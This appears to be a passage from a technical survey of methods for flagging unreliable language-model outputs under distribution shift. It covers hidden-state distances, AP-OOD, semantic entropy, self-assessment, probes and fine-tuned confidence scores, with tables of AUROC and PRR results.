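These experiments tested whether a question came from outside the model's specialty, not whether the answer was wrong. That suits Zhang and colleagues' purpose of deciding whether to send a question to the specialist or to a general model.

### Relative distance

In their work on summarisation and translation, Ren and colleagues measured unfamiliarity from hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it reads and writes. Their method has four steps:

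1. Average the final-layer hidden states over all the tokens of a text, which gives one vector z. The input and the output each get their own vector.
2. Fit a multivariate normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to the vectors of training examples (10,000 of them for summarisation).
3. Fit another, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to the vectors of general web text.
4. For a new text, compute its distance from each distribution and subtract.

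The distance is the Mahalanobis distance, in which a gap counts for less in directions where the data vary a lot:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu), \qquad \mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

MD₀ is the same formula with μ₀ and Σ₀. A positive relative distance (RMD) suggests that the text is unfamiliar.

A simple example with two independent features, both with mean 0, shows what the subtraction adds. In the training data, each feature has a standard deviation of 1. In web text, the standard deviation is 1 for feature A and 3 for feature B. A text that is 3 units from the mean only in feature A has a distance of 9 from both distributions, so its relative distance is 0. A text that is 3 units from the mean only in feature B has a distance of 9 from the training data and 1 from web text, so its relative distance is 8. Both texts are equally far from the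 training data, but only the second looks more like web text than like the training data.

The relative distance is closely related to the likelihood ratio. The negative log-density of a normal distribution is half the Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the relative distance is twice the log of p₀(z)/p(z), plus a constant. But these densities describe the text's averaged hidden states instead of its tokens.

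The table gives AUROCs for telling other texts from BBC articles, the summariser's fine-tuning data.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail (near) | Newsroom (near) | ForumSum (far) | SAMSum (far) | Reddit (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article, plain distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.977 | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| Article, relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Summary, plain distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
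| Summary, relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity, by contrast, detected the near shifts poorly. Subtracting the background distance helped most when the score was computed from the article. Scores computed from the summary worked well even without the subtraction. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because bad summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from the human-written summaries in the training data.

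In translation, the relative distance of the input had an AUROC between 0.798 and 0.969 on eight of the nine test sets. The ninth was legal text, which closely resembled the training data, so the AUROC of 0.389 there is hardly a failure.

### Combining distance with perplexity

A publisher may not want to reject every article from another news source, since many of the summaries will be good, so Ren and colleagues tested how well each score predicted human ratings of the summaries. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs of summaries that the score and the ratings rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

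| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

With only 100 summaries from each source, chance alone could easily produce values up to about 0.13. Even so, the two scores seem to complement each other. Perplexity is somewhat useful on familiar articles but of little use on texts far from the training data, and the reverse is true of distance.

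The combined score in the table is the sum of a summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance scores 115, and one at the 60th and 30th scores 90, so the system would drop the first summary before the second. Ranks put the two measures on a common scale without graded examples. A linear regression fitted to graded examples did only slightly better, with a τ of 0.422 over all four sources.

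Ren and colleagues measured the gain in quality by dropping the worst-scoring summaries first, plotting the average human rating of the rest, and computing the area under the curve. The area was 0.458 for perplexity, 0.474 for distance and 0.478 for the combination. The combination improved on perplexity by about 4%, or a little over a tenth of a point on the five-point rating scale, and most of this gain came from distance alone. In translation, distance alone was slightly worse than perplexity (0.623 against 0.627 on an automatic quality measure), but combining them gave 0.647, so both clearly contributed.

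These gains depend on the mix of inputs. Half of the rated summaries came from Reddit and SAMSum, where quality was poor, and filtering by the combined score removed those summaries first. On BBC articles alone, adding distance didn't help. The improvement on CNN and Daily Mail articles is more relevant to near shift, but part of it may come from catching the model's stock reply. Ren and colleagues print the three CNN and Daily Mail summaries with the worst combined scores, and two of them are "All images are copyrighted".

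### Weighting tokens instead of averaging them

Averaging a text's hidden states can hide what is unusual about it. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. In familiar texts, one token's hidden state is near (1, 1) and the other's is near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, they are near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so a distance based on the average can't be used to distinguish them.

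Their detector learns several vectors $w_j$ and uses each to compute a different weighted average of the token vectors $z_s$:

$$\bar z_j = \sum_s a_{js} z_s, \qquad a_{js} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_j^{\top} z_s)}{\sum_{r}\exp(\beta\, w_j^{\top} z_{r})}, \qquad d^2 = \sum_j \bigl(w_j^{\top}\bar z_j - w_j^{\top}\mu_j\bigr)^2$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the same kind of weighted average over the whole training set. When β is 0, every token gets equal weight and the method can reproduce the plain Mahalanobis distance. With a larger β, the tokens most similar to $w_j$ dominate. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the vectors to keep familiar texts at a small distance. A penalty stops the vectors from shrinking to zero.

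The table compares average AUROCs for detecting shift. All three scores use the model's output in the first two rows and the input text in the last row.

| Task | Perplexity | Plain distance | Weighted tokens (AP-OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.638 | 0.860 | 0.964 |
| Translation | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.774 |
| General text, Pythia-160M | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, a near shift, AP-OOD had an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.417 for perplexity. At a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, AP-OOD flagged 70% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and perplexity flagged 22%. That 22% is well above the earlier estimate of 3%, which assumed normal distributions, so a minority of these summaries must have had unusually high perplexity.

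Only Pythia-160M, of these models, has the same basic design as today's chatbots, though it is tiny. Plain distance did worse than perplexity on Pythia-160M, so the good results for distance in summarisation may not carry over to chatbots.

Hofmann and colleagues also repeated some of the measurements by Ren and colleagues. The relative distance of summaries again worked well under near shift, with AUROCs of 0.934 and 0.974. But the AUROC for the plain distance of summaries fell from 0.944 to 0.627 on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

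The translation results changed even more. In the original experiment, the model was more confident on IT text and subtitles than on familiar text, with AUROCs below 0.36 for perplexity. Hofmann and colleagues trained a new model on the same collection of translations and got an AUROC of 0.913 on both. They trained for 100,000 steps instead of two million and used a different optimiser, but it isn't clear whether either difference caused the change. This weakens the translation counterexample described earlier, because whether confidence rises or falls on unfamiliar text seems to depend on details of the training or the test.

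### Length differences and backward rankings

A detector can look good just because the unfamiliar texts are longer. Saghir tested this on text messages, with normal messages as the reference and spam as the shifted group. One score, adapted from a hallucination detector, measures how spread out the tokens' hidden states are and how much they change between layers. Its AUROC was 0.919. When Saghir drew equal numbers of normal and spam messages from each length bin, the AUROC fell to 0.530, so the score had mostly been detecting length.

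Length can also hide a useful signal. The MultiArith study's trajectory score tracks how representations change between layers, and an adapted version of it rose from 0.528 to 0.805 after length matching. However, matching discards messages whose lengths are common in only one group, so part of any change could come from testing on a different set of messages.

These results suggest that message length may explain a case in which raw likelihood beat the ratio. On the same collection of text messages, Zhang and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.960 for the raw likelihood of Llama 2 7B and 0.866 for the ratio. They point out that spammers misspell words on purpose. If both models give a misspelling a low probability, dividing one likelihood by the other removes that signal. But when Saghir compared messages of similar length using a small Qwen model, spam usually had lower perplexity than normal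 messages (AUROC 0.298). Spam messages are longer on average, so whole-text likelihood may have reflected their length rather than their spelling. The studies used different models, so this isn't certain.

Matching lengths didn't fix the backward rankings described earlier, in which hateful tweets tended to be closer to the reference than ordinary tweets. The reason is that the average squared distance of a group G has two parts:

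$$\mathbb{E}_G[d^2] = \underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^{\top}P(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{distance of the group's centre}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{tr}(PC)}_{\text{spread around that centre}}$$

Here ν and C are the group's mean and covariance, μ is the mean of the reference data, and P is approximately the inverse of the reference data's covariance. Compared with ordinary tweets, hateful tweets scored 0.38 higher on the first part because their mean was farther from μ, but 2.08 lower on the second because they were more tightly clustered. Their average squared distance was therefore 1.69 lower. Ordinary tweets were scattered widely around μ, and many were farther from it than the hateful ones.

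The features did contain useful information, since a classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644 on the same tweets, compared with 0.444 for the distance score. Reversing the distance score would help with hateful tweets but make it fail on spam, where it worked as intended (0.742). Knowing when to reverse it requires labelled examples. Saghir tested only small models and didn't test relative distance or AP-OOD, so it isn't clear how often those methods have the same problem.

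### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

All of these methods need a reference distribution. A company that fine-tuned a summariser on its own articles can easily supply one, but it is much harder to find one for a general chatbot. As Hofmann and colleagues note, the training data are often proprietary, and when training has several phases, it is unclear which data should count as familiar. Outside users of a closed model usually can't get its hidden states or its base model's probabilities either.

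Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject some good answers. In the translation experiment by Ren and colleagues, the model translated news from 2014 better than held-out sentences from its training distribution. Yet relative distance tended to mark the news as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.798. If the distances are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the held-out sentences would flag about a third of the news sentences.

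The opposite error, keeping a wrong answer, is more worrying. In the earlier example, the request for an obscure chemist's biography is worded like every other biography request. The chemist's name is only a few tokens long, so it may barely move the averaged hidden states. It is also improbable under both the base model and the fine-tuned one, so it largely cancels out of the likelihood ratio. If the model confidently makes up a biography in the usual style, both perplexity and distance could be low, and the combined score would rank the made-up biography among the answers to keep.

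## Sampling several answers, self-assessment and probes

A made-up biography of an obscure chemist can look familiar and have a high likelihood, so detecting that it is false requires evidence about the answer itself. This evidence can come from asking the model the same question again to see whether its answer changes, asking it whether the answer is true, or training a classifier on its internal states to predict mistakes.

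### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers, with settings that let the model's word choices vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model usually compares each pair and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

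If $n_k$ of the M answers fall in group k, the simplest version is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{M}\,\log\frac{n_k}{M}$$

Suppose a model answers the question about *Middlemarch* ten times. Four answers are "George Eliot", one is "It was George Eliot", two give her real name, Mary Ann Evans, two name Charles Dickens and one names Jane Austen. Grouped by meaning, the answers form groups of seven, two and one, so the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Without grouping, the entropy of the five different strings is 1.47, and much of that comes from wording. If the grouping model fails to recognize Evans as Eliot, there are four groups and the entropy is 1.22.

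*Why Don't You Know?* tests a version that also uses token probabilities, replacing the fraction inside the logarithm with the total likelihood of the sampled answers in the group.

Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer, and comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 more checks. The result also depends on the sampling settings. If the model always picks the most likely token, all ten answers are identical and the entropy is 0, whether or not the answer is correct.

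Entropy measures uncertainty about the question as a whole, so in the example it is 0.80 whether the system shows the user "George Eliot" or "Charles Dickens". *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) instead scores an answer by the probability of its group, which would be 0.7 for Eliot and 0.2 for Dickens. Another alternative is the degree score, which is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen samples disagree, here 0.46. It can use graded similarities between answers without sorting them into groups.

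The table compares semantic entropy with likelihood, using PRR. The first four rows come from Stacey and colleagues, and the fifth is an average over five models from *Why Don't You Know?*. The last row is an average over three models and three datasets, calculated from results in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) for questions about a supplied text. That row uses perplexity instead of whole-answer likelihood.

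| Test | Likelihood | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Short answers, Gemma 2 9B | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Longer outputs, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Longer outputs, Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| Questions with one right answer | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The short answers averaged about two words, so there was little variation in wording for semantic entropy to correct. On the supplied texts, semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on all three datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, but better on all three with Mistral 7B.

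*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about sampling. It compares 21 methods on trivia, maths and programming, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The degree score and a related measure, a continuous count of the groups, performed best overall, but results depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. On the short answers in the table, the degree score tied with likelihood for Llama (0.57) and did worse for Gemma (0.56 against 0.64).

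None of these comparisons uses questions that get steadily further from the training data. The questions with one right answer come closest to testing missing knowledge. On those, semantic entropy beat likelihood for three of the five models, with an average gain of only 0.009.

### The same mistake ten times

Sampling can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. The semantic entropy is 0 whether all ten answers name Dickens or all ten name Eliot. A model that gives "Dickens" a total probability of 0.95 will produce ten matching wrong answers about 60% of the time. A hundred samples would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.95. Unfamiliar questions can produce such mistakes. On the specialist medical questions that She and colleagues used, resampled answers tended to repeat the same error.

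The model's hidden states might still contain a sign of uncertainty. Liang and colleagues point out that a hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine how probable each meaning is. Each step can discard information but can't add any. In their example, the model gave matching wrong answers to a maths question, but the hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. This single example, from a model with half a billion parameters, shows that such a signal can exist but not how common it is.

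### Asking the model whether it is right

Self-assessment uses the model as its own marker. In one version, the system shows the model the question and its answer, followed by "True/False:", and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$P_{\text{true}} = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Computing it requires one extra pass through the model and access to its token probabilities. The answer's wording affects this score less than it affects likelihood, because the score is the probability of a verdict on the answer rather than of the answer's own words.

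The other version prompts the model to write a probability or percentage, such as "Confidence: 90%". It works even with models that return only text, and requires one short extra reply. The model writes this number as text, so it may not match the model's token probabilities or its accuracy.

Kapoor and colleagues tested both versions on models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They removed the answer options from MMLU, so the models had to write their own answers. More accurate models were not better calibrated, and they were only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Perplexity was also a poor guide, and it was no better in more accurate models. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than grouped samples did, but it was poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

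More recent tests of self-assessment under distribution shift are not encouraging. When Terven and colleagues moved to a new question set, the probability of "True" fell too little for a cut-off to keep the error rate down. The models that Finlay and colleagues trained to state their confidence were badly calibrated on SimpleQA. These results concern cut-offs and calibration, so self-assessment could still rank answers to unfamiliar questions better than likelihood does. It did not rank them better on Wang, Moktar and colleagues' questions about invented entities when people graded the answers, though that test used only one model, from 2023.

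### How the source of uncertainty changes the result

*Why Don't You Know?* also compares 16 methods on its matched sets of single-answer, multiple-answer and vague questions. The sets differ in the reason for uncertainty, not in how far the questions are from the training data. The table shows the average PRR over five models. Semantic density, one of the methods, samples other answers and measures how much of their probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the one shown.

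| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated probability | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density was the best of the 16 methods when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty, but it did worse than likelihood in the other three settings. When a question has several good answers, the model's probability is divided among them, as in the English Civil War example. Its samples also disagree, so sampling doesn't remove the problem.

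Vague questions have the opposite effect, because models usually commit to one interpretation. Three of the five models never asked for clarification on the 539 vague questions, and the other two did so at most 3.5% of the time.

The models differ widely in how well they state their confidence, which the averages don't show. Each pair of figures in the next table gives the PRR of likelihood, then the PRR of the stated probability.

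| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.594 / 0.427 | 0.585 / 0.201 | 0.503 / 0.333 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.564 / 0.437 | 0.461 / 0.338 | 0.394 / 0.415 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.539 / 0.572 | 0.550 / 0.400 | 0.395 / 0.528 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.707 / 0.764 | 0.206 / 0.076 | 0.476 / 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.495 / 0.855 | 0.284 / 0.295 | 0.424 / 0.305 |

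Stated confidence beat likelihood for the three larger models when each question had one right answer. GPT-4.1's high result of 0.855 depends on how it rated a small number of answers, because it made only 28 mistakes on these questions. The advantage of stated confidence almost vanished on questions with several right answers, and stated confidence did worse than likelihood once the test included vague questions.

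For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, however, a few of the methods scored slightly higher on questions with several right answers. A possible explanation in the study is that smaller models have learned only one of the answers and repeat it, while larger models spread their probability over several.

The study also includes a limited test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Other sources of uncertainty again made the methods less effective. These models don't reveal their token probabilities, so outside users can't calculate the likelihood of their answers.

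### What happens to probes under shift

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states whether an answer is right. To train one, researchers collect answers from the model, grade them and record the hidden states behind each answer. They often average the states over an answer's tokens into one list of numbers, then train a small network to predict the grade from it. Scoring a new answer takes almost no extra computation, but probes require graded examples and access to the model's hidden states.

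Published results disagree about whether probes work on new kinds of questions. Stacey and colleagues suspected that this was partly because researchers had tested probes under very different shifts between training and test data. They built a common test called ProbeDrift and trained more than 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples. The test sets stay fixed, and the training data become less similar to them in five stages.

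For example, a probe tested on trivia questions is trained on other questions from the same set, a mixture of nine other datasets, one set of medical questions, three summarisation datasets, or one set of summarised chats. The table gives the PRR of a simple probe on the middle layer's hidden states, averaged over three test sets in each column.

| Probe's training data | Short answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Short answers, Gemma 2 9B | Longer outputs, Llama 3.1 8B |
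|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| *Whole-answer likelihood, no training* | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 |

On short answers from Llama, the probe beat likelihood only when its training data came from the same dataset as the test data. Under shift, its PRR fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. More elaborate probes did no better overall. The only method that beat likelihood under any shift on short answers combined likelihood with distances between hidden states. Its PRR was 0.59 when trained on the nine other datasets, but −0.14 when trained on one other dataset for the same task.

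The score for likelihood stays constant because only the probes' training data change, so it doesn't show that likelihood is robust to distribution shift. Testing that would require varying how familiar the questions are to the language model.

The rows are also only roughly ordered by distance. Training on a single dataset for the same task gave worse results on short answers than training on a different task. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their levels of shift also differ in variety, difficulty and answer length. They ran most tests once, but five repeats of a smaller set showed the same decline.

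### Why probes fail to transfer

The hidden states still contain information about errors on the new questions, since a probe trained on those questions can find it, but the relationship between the states and correctness changes. Stacey and colleagues illustrated this with a very simple linear probe. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the grades was 0.54 when it was trained on TriviaQA and 0.27 when it was trained on summarisation. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with longer answers, the correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.09.

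Some design choices matter much more under shift than on familiar data. With Llama, a probe on the last layer scored 0.54 on short answers from its own training dataset, not far below the middle-layer probe's 0.63. After training on several datasets for a different task, the last-layer probe scored −0.14 and the middle-layer probe 0.35. A developer who tested only on familiar questions could easily miss this difference. Quadrupling the training data helped only a little.

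Restricting what a probe can learn may make it more robust. Bakman and colleagues' probe uses three directions in the model's hidden states. To find the first, they have the model process the same answer with instructions to "look at the context" or to "use your own knowledge", and take the main direction in which the hidden states differ. They find the second by comparing instructions to be honest with instructions to lie, and the third by comparing supplied text with and without the right answer. The probe measures how far an answer's hidden state extends in each direction and learns only one weight per direction.

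With 256 graded examples, this probe had a higher PRR than perplexity in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. It also held up better than a standard probe when Bakman and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. But all three datasets consist of questions about a supplied text, so the training and test questions were fairly similar.

The results for longer outputs depend heavily on the grader. Stacey and colleagues mainly used an automatic measure of factual consistency. One of them also compared pairs of outputs by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measure's agreement with these preferences was 0.84 for trivia answers but only 0.32 for summaries of BBC articles. When they instead used GPT-5's grades for both training and testing, the probe's PRR on PubMedQA was 0.69 when the data was familiar, 0.31 after training on the nine other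 datasets and 0.46 after training on a different task.

Probes may therefore be more useful for long answers than the table suggests, but this evidence comes from one dataset and one model, and the probe may partly have learned quirks of GPT-5's grading. The chance-level result for likelihood on longer outputs also depends on the automatic measure, so it is somewhat uncertain.

### Training the model to recognise its mistakes

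Kapoor and colleagues went further than a probe and fine-tuned the language model itself to predict whether answers were right. They added small components to the model and trained them on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets. The model learned to reply yes or no when asked whether an answer was correct, and the probability of "yes" became the confidence score. A penalty kept its predictions close to those of the original model. Without the penalty, the average expected calibration error rose from 10.8% to 29.9%.

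The resulting confidence scores transferred well in three tests:

- They worked about as well on social science questions as on other subjects, although the training data contained almost none.
- They remained useful when the training questions had answer options and the test questions didn't, or the reverse.
- They were lower on unanswerable questions than the untrained model's self-assessments were.

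About 1,000 graded examples worked almost as well as the full 20,000. A probe on the unmodified model did not transfer well from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. But that probe used the last layer, which Stacey and colleagues later found to be a poor choice under distribution shift. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning.

In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so the model could learn only which kinds of question tend to produce mistakes. It still did about as well as a probe, though clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. Part of the fine-tuned model's confidence score therefore seems to come from recognising error-prone topics, and that part may not carry over to a topic missing from the training data.

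These results come from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that are now several generations old, and newer tests of trained confidence have had mixed results. Stacey and colleagues tested a 2025 hallucination detector that combines similar fine-tuning with a probe. Its training data included 10,000 examples with labels for individual names and other details. On Llama 3.1 8B, its average PRR was 0.38 on short answers, compared with 0.57 for likelihood, and −0.02 on longer outputs. It did worse than likelihood even on TriviaQA, which was part of its training data. However, its developers designed it to flag details within long texts, and Stacey and colleagues treated each whole answer as a single detail.

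The evidence on calibration is better. Zollo and colleagues' learned predictor stayed better calibrated than raw likelihood on question-answering datasets it was not trained on.

### Falling back on likelihood

If probes work on familiar data and likelihood needs no training, a system could switch between them. Stacey and colleagues do this by measuring how far an answer's hidden states are from the probe's training data. Let R be the answer's rank by distance among the training examples, from 0 for the nearest to 1 for the farthest. The weights are

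$$w_{\text{likelihood}} = \min(1,\; R + 0.5), \qquad w_{\text{probe}} = 1 - w_{\text{likelihood}}$$

An answer with an R of 0.2 gets 70% of its score from likelihood and 30% from the probe. Once R reaches 0.5, the probe has no effect. The method combines percentile ranks, so a live system would need a set of earlier answers to rank each new one against.

On short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.66 on the dataset the probe was trained on and 0.61 after training on nine other datasets, compared with 0.57 for likelihood alone. Under the three larger shifts, it matched likelihood at 0.57 because it had stopped using the probe. With Gemma, after training on the nine other datasets, it scored slightly worse than likelihood, at 0.61 against 0.64. It didn't solve the problem of longer outputs, where the likelihood score it fell back on was no better than chance.

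The larger shifts in this test made the questions unfamiliar to the probe, but the language model received the same questions every time. The experiment didn't test questions unfamiliar to both, for which the method relies entirely on likelihood.
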